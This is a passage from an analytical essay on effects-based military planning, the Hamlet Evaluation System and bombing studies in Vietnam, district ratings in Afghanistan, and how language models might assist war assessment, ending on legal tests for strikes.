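Planners have good reason to be confident about the top rows of the table. Turbines and generators spin fast, need delicate balancing and are hard to replace. Whether the capital loses power when they are damaged depends on the rest of the grid, and an engineer with a map of the power lines can calculate this. According to Griffith, Iraq had 19 generating stations in 1990 and used only slightly more than half their capacity at peak times, so it could have lost several without a shortage.

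Even a power grid is a closed system only as long as the people who run it behave as expected. Deptula reports that some Iraqi managers switched off their own power stations to save them from attack, which gave the planners the effect they wanted without having to attack those stations. In another war, the managers might have kept the stations running and sent out repair crews every night.

The power cuts in Iraq harmed civilians more than the leaders and armed forces they were meant to affect. Leaders and armed forces prepare for power cuts, so they could carry on without the national grid. Hospitals lost power, water purification broke down, and damaged sewage systems contaminated the water supply. Griffith cites an estimate that 70,000 people died as an indirect result, and other estimates are higher.

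Predictions fail at the step from hardship to a government's decision. Griffith found that bombing electricity to lower morale had not changed governments' behaviour. Bombing it to make the war more damaging for leaders had not worked either, because most had gone to war with high resolve. He found support only for bombing it to reduce war production, and only in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons. Russia's later attacks on Ukraine fit these findings, since they blacked out much of the country in the winter of 2022–23 but the Ukrainian government did not accept Moscow's terms.

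Kosovo is the best case on the other side. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 before Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, accepted its terms. In the RAND study *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, Hosmer (2001) concludes that the bombing of infrastructure made both the public and officials in Belgrade keener to end the war. Milosevic also believed that if he refused NATO's terms of 2 June, massively destructive bombing would follow and he might lose power as a result. Hosmer judges that the cumulative effect of air power was decisive, but he also counts Moscow's eventual endorsement of the terms among the causes.

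The last links in the chain can hold, but in Hosmer's account they held because of what Milosevic expected to happen next and what his most important foreign supporter did. A planner in March 1999 had no data on either, so no one could have calculated beforehand the decision that Hosmer explained two years later.

### Mattis's guidance

Mattis took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007 and the following August told its staff to stop using, sponsoring or exporting effects-based operations, operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis. His reasons depend on a distinction between closed systems and other targets. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008), he accepts that the methods help against closed systems such as power grids, roads and railways, where a staff can measure what its attacks achieve. He also credits the methods with making planners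 think harder about the outcomes they wanted and with improving assessment, which used to stop at counting damage.

In his view, leaders, societies and political systems are different because they adapt and have free will. He wrote that "it is not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action", and he thought no amount of technology or training would change this. He also had practical reasons for the ban. The methods required more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could get, and led headquarters to ask for more and more information. They also required large staffs, centralised decisions and produced orders that subordinates could not understand. He wanted commanders to state their purpose clearly and let their subordinates work out how to achieve it.

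Taken literally, Mattis's remark about prediction would rule out ordinary military planning. An officer who sends a battalion to take a bridge is predicting that holding it will help, and Mattis asks for orders that link means to achievable ends. He was objecting to a planning process that works only if detailed predictions about people come true. A settlement model may not need such detailed predictions, since a rough estimate was enough to rank the depot above the commander.

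The practical complaints are weaker now, but the complaint about prediction still stands. Language models can read thousands of reports and draft the links between nodes in hours, so a database no longer takes a year to build. That removes much of the work Mattis objected to, but it doesn't show that the links are right. If anything, a large and plausible database is now easier to produce than to check.

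He sounds more certain than his evidence justifies. Much of that evidence is other officers' opinions and quotations from Clausewitz and General Sherman. He mentions mediocre results in exercises, experiments and operations, but gives no figures. The only case he examines at any length is Israel's war in Lebanon.

### Lebanon, 2006

Israel fought Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, for 34 days in the summer of 2006. The Israeli army had recently adopted a doctrine that borrowed from effects-based operations. Drawing on a US Army study, Mattis reports that the doctrine's supporters had come to believe that precise air attacks on critical military systems could completely immobilise an enemy, and that Israel would need few or no ground troops. The doctrine aimed to create a "cognitive perception of defeat" among the enemy, but Hezbollah was still firing rockets on the last day of the war.

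Mattis acknowledges that the army performed poorly for several reasons, but he cites postwar assessments that its reliance on these concepts was one of the main ones. He reports that thousands of officers could not understand the terminology and that commanders interpreted their orders differently. The army had also neglected the training of infantry, armour and artillery to fight together.

This is good evidence against the doctrine as Israel used it, but much weaker evidence that political effects are unpredictable, because the causes are hard to separate. An army with confusing orders and badly trained ground troops would probably have struggled even if its analysts had understood Hezbollah perfectly. The theory also fit Hezbollah poorly, since small groups of fighters with hidden rockets do not depend on a few central nodes the way a national air-defence network does.

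The political result is harder to judge than the military one. Two weeks after the ceasefire, Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said he would not have ordered the raid that began the war if he had known how Israel would respond. The border then stayed fairly quiet until October 2023. The destruction may have deterred Hezbollah, or Hezbollah may have needed time to rearm, and its involvement in Syria's civil war from about 2012 would have given it reason to avoid a second front. An analyst would have called the campaign a failure in 2006 but might not have in 2015, and could not have said at either date how much of the quiet the bombing had caused.

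### The Air Force's reply

Airmen replied that Mattis had condemned Joint Forces Command's version of the idea rather than the original. *The Assault on EBO* (2013), published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which advocates for the Air Force, argues that the command itself had added the net assessment and the systems analysis over Air Force objections. Deptula said that the command had turned a way of thinking into a checklist of dozens of steps. Two Air Force colonels, P. Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, wrote that it had "weighed down a useful concept with an unworkable software approach to war". The magazine also suspected that money was a motive for the criticism, since a doctrine that gives air power the main role threatens the budgets of the Army and the Marines.

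This is partly right. Joint Forces Command's own description confirms that the command developed the database and the effect-node-action chains. Even Van Riper agreed that Warden and Deptula had been right to make targeting officers think about whole systems, and that the command's version had caused most of the harm. Armed Forces Journal adds that the Air Force had never promised perfect prediction in its doctrine, and had warned there that foresight about complex systems "can never be a perfect science".

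But the software was not the only source of overconfidence. Warden's rings and Deptula's essay both infer effects on the enemy's decisions from effects on its machinery, without evidence for that step, and neither relied on software. The defence also makes the concept very hard to test. In a comment on Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008), Ken White quotes another critic, Wilf Owen, who complained that the idea changed whenever anyone criticised it. Its supporters credited the concept for successes and blamed failures on people who had applied it badly. Carpenter and Andrews, for example, called it "combat proven" in Iraq in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999. White replied that neither campaign had achieved much until forces went in on the ground.

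Deptula told officers at a workshop that effects-based operations are "not a process", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A way of thinking can guide a good planner, but this defence is little help to anyone designing a decision aid, because it gives up the process that a programmer would need for a machine to run.

### What doctrine kept

Mattis had no power to rewrite joint doctrine, and the Joint Staff said only that most of the construct had never entered it. He said doctrine had rightly kept several related practices: studying a society's history, culture and politics, using mission analysis to clarify the commander's purpose, analysing nodes when choosing targets, and assessing progress at regular intervals.

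The word "effects" also remained in use. A few years later, the Air Force put the effects-based approach into a single doctrine document, which described it as a way of thinking. NATO, whose version Mattis had explicitly excluded from his criticism, still places effects between actions and decisive conditions. A planner today could therefore write the chain in the missile war, from a strike on a headquarters to open shipping, but would not have a database that filled in the upper links.

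Some officers thought that better tools might eventually supply those links. In an essay for English and Coombs's *Effects-Based Approaches to Operations* (2008), J.F. Cottingham, a Canadian colonel, distinguished two versions of the idea. The first dealt with winning battles and had matured because precise weapons had made an old idea practical. The second would use diplomacy, aid and information as well as force, but the technology it needed was not yet available.

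### Simulated societies

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already paying for some of that technology. Its COMPOEX programme (Conflict Modeling, Planning and Outcomes Experimentation) joined separate models of a country's politics, economy, society and infrastructure. Planners entered a series of military and civilian actions and saw a range of possible results over the following months or years. COMPOEX calculated how a change in one system would spread to the others, whereas operational net assessment had listed the links between systems.

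The calculation was hard to validate. Experts could judge whether the simulated country behaved plausibly, but a plausible simulation can still be wrong about the effect of a particular action. Nobody can try two different plans in the same country over the same year and compare the results. COMPOEX did not become a standard tool for American planning staffs.

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, which DARPA began in 2007, had a narrower task, and its forecasts could be checked. It forecast five kinds of trouble, including rebellions and international crises, in 29 Asian and Pacific countries. Its developers fitted their models to earlier years and tested them on later years they had held back. Lockheed Martin developed the system further for government users and in 2015 released the underlying data, a huge collection of political events that software had extracted from news stories.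 Many academics have since used the data.

About ten years later DARPA returned to the question of causes. One programme, Causal Exploration, aimed to help planners model what drives a conflict. Another, Ground Truth, tested whether researchers can find causes in a society at all. Some teams built simulated societies and kept their rules secret. Other teams could collect data from these societies, much as social scientists do from real ones, and then had to explain the rules, predict what would happen next, and prescribe an action that would bring about a given result.

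This solved the problem that had defeated COMPOEX, because the organisers knew the true rules and could run an artificial society again with a different action. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, who analysed the results in 2022, found some evidence that performance was affected by how complex a society was and how well a team understood what caused events in it, but no evidence that having more data affected performance. The artificial societies were far simpler than real ones and had no enemy trying to mislead the researchers. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that more sensors and reports will be enough to reveal what a strike would do to a peace process.

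### Forecasting a war and choosing a strike

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, now publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. In its latest contest, outside teams forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. Teams had to give a spread of probabilities instead of a single number, so that the organisers could penalise false confidence as well as error. This test was much stricter than any that effects-based operations had to pass.

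Success at this task can look more impressive than it is, because wars tend to continue. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are at war, and that next month one war ends and another begins in a different country. A forecaster who predicts no change gets 98 of the 100 countries right but misses both changes. Rare changes like these, including ceasefires, are what people most want to predict.

Even an excellent forecast of ceasefires would not tell a commander what to strike. The forecast gives the chance of a ceasefire as things stand. The commander needs two figures, the chance if the strike goes ahead (*h*₁) and the chance if it does not (*h*₀), and the political effect of the strike is the difference between them:

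effect = *h*₁ − *h*₀

In the example of the depot and the commander, killing the commander had an effect of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. In a real war only one of the two futures happens, so nobody observes this difference. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing cases, and careless comparisons produce misleading estimates.

Suppose a researcher has records of 100 wars. The defender was weak and isolated in half of them and strong in the other half. Attackers bombed the power grid mostly when the defender was weak, because its air defences were poor. The invented figures show how many wars ended within a year.

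| | Attacker bombed the grid | Attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defender | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Strong defender | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All wars | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Bombing the grid did not change the chance that a war would end within a year, whether the defender was weak or strong. Wars in which the grid was bombed were still more than twice as likely to end within a year, because attackers bombed the grid more often when the defender was weak. A forecaster who knows only that the attacker is bombing the grid should therefore give the higher probability. But a commander who relies on the same figures and bombs a strong defender's grid will not shorten the war. This mistake becomes more tempting as the model's forecasts improve.

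Here the researcher could correct the error by comparing weak defenders with other weak defenders and strong ones with other strong ones. But real wars also differ in unrecorded ways, such as a secret offer that made one government ready to settle just as the bombing began. Causal evidence therefore has to come from situations in which something close to chance decided who was attacked. Two examples are Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts on insurgent leaders and a study of Vietnam that used the way a computer rounded villages' scores.

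Such situations are much more common for small, repeated actions than for rare and important ones. An air force may hit hundreds of villages and call off other attacks because of cloud. It will bomb a national grid in perhaps one war in ten years, and it may never again face a general who is both commanding a missile force and talking to mediators. As a result, we have the least evidence about the attacks with the greatest political stakes. Wargames in which language models play the enemy can supply thousands of extra cases, but they show how the models behave, and the real government may behave differently.

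Designers could still build Mattis's distinction into the software. Operational net assessment recorded the reasoning behind its links, and a modern version could also mark whether each link rests on an engineer's calculation, a comparison of past cases, or one person's opinion. For the strike on the missile general, the claim that the brigades lose their central command might rest on a map of the radio network. The claim that the enemy can no longer keep a ceasefire would rest on one analyst's opinion, and the entry should give that analyst's name and telephone number.

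## Can political progress be measured in a war?

A decision aid that estimates the political effect of a strike can improve only if someone records what happened afterwards. A change in whom villagers obey is harder to record than a crater. The United States tried to measure such changes in Vietnam, where it built one of the first computerised scores of political control, and in Afghanistan, where it rated districts and counted attacks.

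### Counting the dead in Vietnam

*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, starts by contrasting that war with Normandy in 1944, where Allied commanders could tell from a map whether they were winning. Even in the worst weeks in Normandy, when the Allies counted their progress in hedgerows, each hedgerow they took brought them closer to Germany. Vietnam had no front line, and an American battalion could win a battle in a district without changing who collected taxes there at night.

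The army's best-known substitute for territory was the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after fighting. American leaders hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, would lose fighters faster than they could recruit them. But a body count measures only losses. Suppose the Viet Cong lose 1,000 fighters a month and recruit 900, so their force shrinks by 100. Heavier bombing then raises losses to 1,200, and anger at the bombing raises recruitment to 1,300. The body count has risen 20%, but the force is now growing by 100 a month.

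Units also counted dead civilians as enemy fighters, and had a reason to, because parts of the army treated the body count as a measure of success. *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017), an economic study of the war, cites a 1970 internal report by the army's general counsel on whether the body count encouraged soldiers to break the rules on opening fire. The general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. Using the body count to measure success was a deadly example of what later became known as Goodhart's law.

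Daddis rejects the common story that the army counted nothing else. In February 1966 Washington gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander, several goals for the year, including raising the share of the population living in secure areas. Westmoreland thought he had to wear down the enemy's units first. In Operation Attleboro that autumn, 18 American and three South Vietnamese battalions fought a Viet Cong division. One day's bombardment caused 170 enemy casualties for one American death. According to Daddis, the Americans were so busy hunting enemy formations that they overlooked the Viet Cong's political organisation in the villages, which gave it much of its power.

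### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which the US mission started in January 1967 at the request of the secretary of defense, dealt with those villages directly. Several hamlets, or small settlements, make up a village. Every month, about 220 American district advisers graded each hamlet in their districts on military, political, economic and social questions. The grades ran from A, for a fully pacified hamlet, down to E, with a separate category for hamlets the Viet Cong controlled. Provincial officials reviewed the grades and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

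The army soon hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a firm known for simulating American elections, to check the grades. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), American teams questioned advisers in 40 districts, while students from Saigon University interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned these interviews into their own grades and compared them with the advisers'. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

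| Correlation with the advisers' grades | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | Not available | Not available |

Observers agreed fairly well about security but much less about development, which covered areas such as schools, clinics and public works. The residents' grades were barely related to the advisers'. They were within one letter of each other in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%. The comparison is a little unfair, because residents knew enough to answer on only 16 of the system's 35 topics. Even so, the study's verdict that the system as a whole was "basically sound" looks generous. Pool and colleagues also point out that they tested only whether observers agreed, because nobody had a true measure of pacification to check the grades against.

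The data were thinnest in the most dangerous places. The interviewers stayed out of hamlets graded E or under Viet Cong control. Many advisers also had trouble getting to dangerous hamlets. Of the 11 who thought security in their district was poor, seven had visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets, compared with three of the 14 who thought it was good.

Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers raised their grades as their tours went on. They still recommended that the army judge advisers on candour and accuracy rather than on the progress they reported. They also suggested that an adviser who changed a grade after learning more about a hamlet should mark the new grade with an asterisk, so that nobody would think the hamlet itself had changed.

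### How a computer replaced the adviser's grade

Critics of the first version thought the grades depended too much on each adviser's impressions. A consulting firm designed a replacement, which the Americans tested in 1969 and adopted in 1970. Advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, with the help of South Vietnamese officials who visited hamlets and interviewed people. The questions included whether armed enemy forces had entered the inhabited part of the hamlet, whether the government collected taxes there systematically, whether the village chief was present at night as well as by day, and whether people could buy pork or fresh fruit at the market.

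A mainframe computer then calculated the grade. It sorted most of the questions into 19 topics, such as enemy military activity and public health. For each topic, it started with an equal probability that the hamlet belonged to each of the five classes, then used a standard formula called Bayes's rule to update these probabilities based on the answers.

Suppose that enemy soldiers entered a hamlet "sporadically". Suppose also that advisers would give this answer for 2% of A hamlets, 8% of B, 20% of C, 35% of D and 35% of E. Because the program starts with equal odds and these invented figures add up to 100%, they are also the new probabilities that the hamlet belongs to each class. An A is worth 5 points and an E is worth 1, so the hamlet's score is:

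5 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.35 = 2.07

The program rounds this to 2, a D. It does the same for every topic and then combines the rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade is left.

The result still depended on opinion, which entered at an earlier step, even though it looked objective. To get the percentages for one topic, the designers sent officers a survey that began "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers disagreed widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest.

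The rule for combining scores also affected the grades. The program averaged two scores at a time and rounded down. Four topics with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 have an average of 4, but the program would turn the first pair into 4 and the second into 3, then combine these into 3. In 1971 the designers changed how topics were combined so that economic ones had less influence. A hamlet's grade could therefore change even if every answer stayed the same. NARA's *User Note* (2023), the US National Archives' guide to the surviving data, lists separate files for 1967–69, 1969–71 and 1971–74.

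### Bombing on either side of a rounding line

Air planners used the grade as one factor in deciding where to bomb. Planners may choose places where the insurgency is already growing, so Dell and Querubin used the computer's rounding to separate the effect of the bombing from the reasons for it. A hamlet that scored 4.4999 on a topic received a 4, and one that scored 4.5001 received a 5. Where this changed the final grade, planners saw a B and an A, although the two hamlets were practically the same. The mainframe had never printed the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from the original answers and the tables of percentages.

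In the quarter after the computer assigned a grade, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in hamlets just above one. The average share was 28%. The grade had no clear effect on where ground troops or development teams went. In the 1969 trial, the computer calculated grades but planners did not receive them. Falling just below a threshold then made no clear difference to bombing, which suggests that the grade itself led to the extra bombing.

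The effect of the bombing follows from a division:

effect of bombing = difference in outcome at the threshold ÷ difference in bombing at the threshold

In the next quarter, hamlets just below a threshold were about 3.6 percentage points less likely to count as secure. Dividing this by 5.4 gives 0.67, so a hamlet with the average amount of bombing was about 19 percentage points (0.67 × 28) less likely to count as secure than one with none.

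Dell and Querubin also estimated effects over the whole period until American forces withdrew. The table compares a hamlet bombed at the average rate with one that was not bombed.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | +27 | 38% |
| Viet Cong political branch active | +25 | 25% |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | +9 | 16% |
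| Government collects taxes systematically | −25 | 70% |
| All posts on the village committee filled | −21 | 84% |
| Children have access to primary school | −16 | 88% |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | −13 | 29% |

The guerrilla squads matter most for interpreting these results because their members came from the village itself, so the increase cannot simply mean that the Viet Cong moved fighters in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also found little evidence that bombing one village made its neighbours safer. The lower part of the table is relevant to American war aims because the United States wanted to leave behind a South Vietnamese state that could survive without American support. A government that fills its committees, runs schools and collects taxes is much closer to that aim than one that does not.

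The system then made the harm worse. Bombing reduced a hamlet's security, which lowered its next grade, and the lower grade made more bombing likely. Each grade may have been accurate, but it was a mistake to treat it as a reason to bomb because, like a forecast of ceasefires, it did not show what a strike would change. A modern system that scored political control and passed the scores to a targeting list could repeat this mistake even with much better data.

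The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% range for the guerrilla squads of about 5 to 49 percentage points. Effects on the economy were weaker, and the study found no clear harm to health care. The results apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of the grade. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever the grade, and those strikes may have worked better. A typical fighter-bomber of the time dropped only half its bombs within 447 feet of the target, so the figures do not carry over directly to a precise missile strike on a headquarters.

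Most of the outcomes also come from the HES questionnaires. An adviser might have reported less Viet Cong activity to show that bombing worked, or more to justify it. Dell and Querubin therefore checked military records and opinion surveys, and found effects in the same direction. South Vietnamese officials continued to collect the HES data for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effects for that year were not clearly different from the earlier ones.

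The study also compares two approaches to fighting on the ground. US Marines commanded the northernmost region of South Vietnam until March 1970 and put small units into villages, where they worked with local forces and supported schools and clinics. The US Army commanded the region to the south and relied more on firepower. Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the Marines' side had better schooling and health care and fewer Viet Cong attacks, but the Viet Cong's political branch was about as active on both sides. In a wider area, people on the Marines' side were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. Other differences between the two services may have contributed to these results, and some people may have told the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

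### What flawed scores can still show

In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) used the same HES data to study where each side killed civilians, and found regular patterns. The insurgents killed chosen individuals mostly in places where they had more control than the government but not full control. American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mainly where the insurgents were strongest. Both kinds of violence were less common in the most evenly contested places.

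Kalyvas had already proposed an explanation for this pattern. An armed group needs informers to find its opponents, and people inform only where the group can protect them. Where it has full control, it has few opponents left to kill. Random mistakes by tired or hurried advisers would make the pattern harder to detect, and are very unlikely to have created it. Because the grades partly reflected enemy attacks, some link between grades and violence was to be expected, but that would not explain why the insurgents killed less where they were strongest.

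Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) used the data to study bombing and found, like Dell and Querubin, that it shifted control towards the Viet Cong. Their method was weaker because they used the level of insurgent activity in July and August 1969 to predict which places aircraft would bomb in September, and earlier activity could also affect later activity without any bombing.

Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, asked whether information available during the war could have produced a better scoring rule. They kept the 1969 structure but used a program to find new tables for combining the scores. The program looked for tables that would improve safety, the economy or civic life in the following months, while limiting how many kinds of region the new rule could be expected to harm. The new tables generally gave regions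 higher security scores, which should have meant fewer air strikes. They also gave less weight to military factors and more to social and economic ones.

The idea is attractive because it judges a score by what happens when commanders use it, but the data have a serious problem. Jia and colleagues treat the scores from the last quarter of 1969 as if commanders were already using them, whereas Dell and Querubin report that planners received no scores that year. If so, the scores could not have changed the bombing in that quarter, and the program learned from regional differences that had other causes. The finding that the HES gave too much weight to military factors is plausible, but this study does not establish it.

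Historians and social scientists can use flawed scores in ways a wartime staff cannot. They can compare thousands of hamlets, discard doubtful months and wait decades for the archives to open, while a commander has to decide about one hamlet this week. Even perfect hamlet grades would have left out much of what decided the war. South Vietnam fell in 1975 to a conventional invasion by the North, after American troops had left and Congress had cut aid.

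### District ratings and attack counts in Afghanistan

The coalition in Afghanistan rated districts instead of hamlets. In April 2010 the Pentagon told Congress that the population supported or sympathised with the Afghan government in 29 of the 121 districts the coalition considered most important. A later version of the ratings divided the whole country into 407 districts and put each into one of five categories, from government control to insurgent control. SIGAR, the US inspector general for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, published the totals every quarter. The government controlled or influenced 72% of districts in November 2015 but only 54% in October 2018.

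During that decline the rating became a target. In November 2017 General John Nicholson, the American commander, said that he wanted the government to control 80% of the population within two years. The figure stayed at around 65%. In January 2018 SIGAR reported that the military had told it not to publish the district data. The Pentagon then called that instruction a mistake and released the data. In 2019 the command stopped rating districts, telling SIGAR that the ratings were of limited value to its commander's decisions.

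Counts of enemy-initiated attacks had a similar history. In early 2013 the coalition withdrew its claim that such attacks had fallen by 7% in 2012. They had not fallen, and the coalition had left out some reports from Afghan forces. Shortly afterwards it stopped publishing the count. SIGAR later published attack figures again, but the military withheld them after the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in February 2020, saying the figures were now part of government discussions about the negotiations. There was a reasonable case for this, since a monthly total of Taliban attacks could have put pressure on either side to abandon the talks. But withholding the figures also left the public without this measure when it was most relevant to a settlement.

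Even an accurate count of attacks is ambiguous. A fall in violence can mean either a lull or peace, and in Afghanistan it could also mean that the Taliban had won a district and had nobody left to attack. The count has to be read alongside other evidence, such as who settles land disputes in the district.

Officers also had reasons to report success. Bob Crowley, a US Army colonel who advised commanders on counterinsurgency in 2013 and 2014, told SIGAR's interviewers that "every data point was altered to present the best picture possible". Michael Flynn, a former head of American military intelligence in Afghanistan, told them that commanders arrived for tours of six or nine months, accepted a mission, and all left saying they had accomplished it. Pool and colleagues looked for this pattern among advisers in Vietnam and did not find it, so short tours do not make it inevitable.

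A 2018 SIGAR report on efforts to stabilise Afghan districts found that successes rarely outlasted the presence of coalition troops and civilians. The district ratings could show that the government held a place with the support of foreign forces, but not whether Afghan soldiers would fight for that government once that support ended, and in August 2021 the government collapsed within weeks.

### Arithmetic with ratings

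In his 2011 article *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, Stephen Downes-Martin, a researcher at the US Naval War College, argued that coalition headquarters collected far too many measures and then did invalid arithmetic with them. A common mistake was to turn ratings into numbers and average them.

Ratings such as "contested" and "government control" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since they show who beat whom but not by how much. District ratings are usually coded from 5 for government control to 1 for insurgent control, which assumes that the gaps between ratings are all equal.

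Suppose the northern province has one district under government control and one under insurgent control. The southern province has one contested district and one under insurgent influence. One staff uses the usual codes. A second staff thinks that losing a district completely is much worse than any other change, so it uses 10, 9, 7, 6 and 0. Both sets of codes put the five ratings in the same order.

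| | Average with codes 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Average with codes 10, 9, 7, 6, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| North | (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 | (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5 |
| South | (3 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2.5 | (7 + 6) ÷ 2 = 6.5 |
| Province that looks better | North | South |

The ranking has reversed, although nothing has changed in either province. A headquarters that sends aid or troops to whichever province ranks worse would choose differently depending on which codes it used. The average also does not show that the north may be close to partition while the south is still in dispute.

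Reporting how many districts fall into each category avoids the false arithmetic. SIGAR's published figure of 54% was such a count. Averaging can also be legitimate if a government decides how much worse one category is than another and sets its codes to match, but the codes are then political weights, like *w* in the formula for ranking strikes.

### Connable's alternative

*Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), by the RAND analyst and former Marine officer Ben Connable, compares assessment in Vietnam and Afghanistan and concludes that the centralised approach was wrong in principle, so better arithmetic would not have fixed it. Counterinsurgency is decentralised because each unit adapts to the politics of its own district, but a headquarters that wants a national total has to collect the same measures everywhere. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book groups the resulting faults under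 the choice of what to count, the accuracy and consistency of the numbers, and how people interpret and use them.

The reviewer adds an example of a problem that even perfect data would not solve. Roadside bombs increase in two hamlets whose figures are otherwise identical. The increase is good news in one, where the enemy is making a last effort before it leaves, and bad news in the other, where more insurgents are settling in among the population. Adding the two figures together therefore produces a meaningless total.

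Connable's criticism is persuasive for measures whose meaning depends on local circumstances, but it does not apply to every number. If bombing has the same kind of effect in most hamlets, a comparison of thousands of them can reveal it, as Dell and Querubin's did. That effect is an average, however, and a district officer cannot use it to determine what this month's bombs mean. The criticism is strongest against a headquarters that uses national totals to understand particular places.

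His alternative, which he calls contextual assessment, starts with the units that know a district best. A battalion commander describes the area, explains what is changing and why, and supports the account with whatever figures matter there. The brigade adds its own assessment and passes both up, and higher headquarters do the same. A general or a member of Congress can read the summary and trace any claim back to the district it came from. In the case of the two hamlets, the reader would see a separate explanation of the roadside bombs in each, whereas a centralised system would show a single rising line for both.

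Small Wars Journal (2012) reported that the coalition in Afghanistan had revamped its assessment process by the time the book came out. By 2015, though, the command was again producing figures for the share of districts in each of five categories. Ministers, legislators and journalists want to know whether a war is going better than last year, and they cannot get a quick answer from hundreds of separate accounts.

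### Could language models read the reports?

Language models could make contextual assessment much more practical. Suppose each of 407 districts produces a two-page report every month. That makes 814 pages, which one officer reading a page every two minutes could finish in about 27 hours. A staff could manage this without AI. But if a new commander wants to know how things have changed over five years, the officer would have to read 48,840 pages, which would take about 40 weeks. A language model could search all of them in an afternoon and quote the passages behind each answer.

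An officer could also use a model to ask the same question of every report without making every unit fill in the same form. For example, the officer might ask in which districts people had started taking land disputes to government judges. One report may mention a busy courthouse, and another may describe a family that no longer goes to the Taliban's court. A human analyst would count both as evidence of the same change, and a good model probably would too.

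When the Americans replaced the first version of the HES, they could not recalculate the old grades under the new rules, because nobody had asked the new questions in 1967. Changing definitions would do less damage if officers had written full accounts, because a model could reread them and apply the 1970 definition of security to earlier years. This would work only where the old reports happened to mention the relevant facts. If a report does not mention the village chief, the chief may have been there as usual, or the writer may never have asked.

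Missing reports are a harder problem. The places officials cannot visit are often those where they are losing. A model that has twelve reports from safe districts and none from dangerous ones may produce a fluent summary that describes the province as calm. The system should state when someone last visited each district and how many reports support each conclusion. Satellites could show whether markets are busy or fields are planted, but not whether the farmers accept the government.

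Reports that exaggerate success would mislead a model as easily as they mislead a general. Software could catch some of the exaggeration by comparing a departing commander's last report with the successor's first. If a district drops from "secure" to "contested" in the week of the handover, the change of author is a more likely cause than a change in the district. But once officers knew about the comparison, they could coordinate their reports, and an ambitious officer might use a language model to write an optimistic account with no obvious contradictions. It would still be necessary to reward advisers for candour, a remedy that Pool and colleagues proposed in 1968 and that does not require software.

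The model could also bring back the centralised score. If a minister asks "Are we winning?", the model's answer will depend on how much weight it gives a reopened school in the north against a lost road in the south. Staff who argued about the codes for district ratings could at least see them, whereas a well-written paragraph would hide these weights. It would be safer to ask narrower questions and require the model to show the districts that do not fit its answer.

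There is little evidence on how well models would do this. The MA-Bench planning test gives reason for caution, because models often left out points that they had to infer. Assessing a war depends heavily on inference, and a reader of a summary cannot easily notice what is missing. Researchers could test the idea on archives from Vietnam or Afghanistan by giving a model the reports up to a certain month and asking it which districts would change hands in the following year. But current models were trained on accounts of how both wars ended, so the test would have to disguise names and dates, or use reports about local events that no published history describes.

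## Where political cost enters a strike decision

An officer who must approve or refuse a strike today needs a rule or an estimate, because a measure of what happened last month comes too late. Armed forces already have several such rules and estimates. The law of war limits what they may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept. Commands add their own lists, thresholds and approval levels, partly for political reasons.

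### What counts as a military advantage

The main legal tests are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the tests in broadly similar form. An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Soldiers are generally lawful targets because of their status, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

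The second test is proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers judge commanders by what they could reasonably have expected beforehand. The treaty provides no formula for weighing deaths against military advantage, so two honest commanders may disagree.

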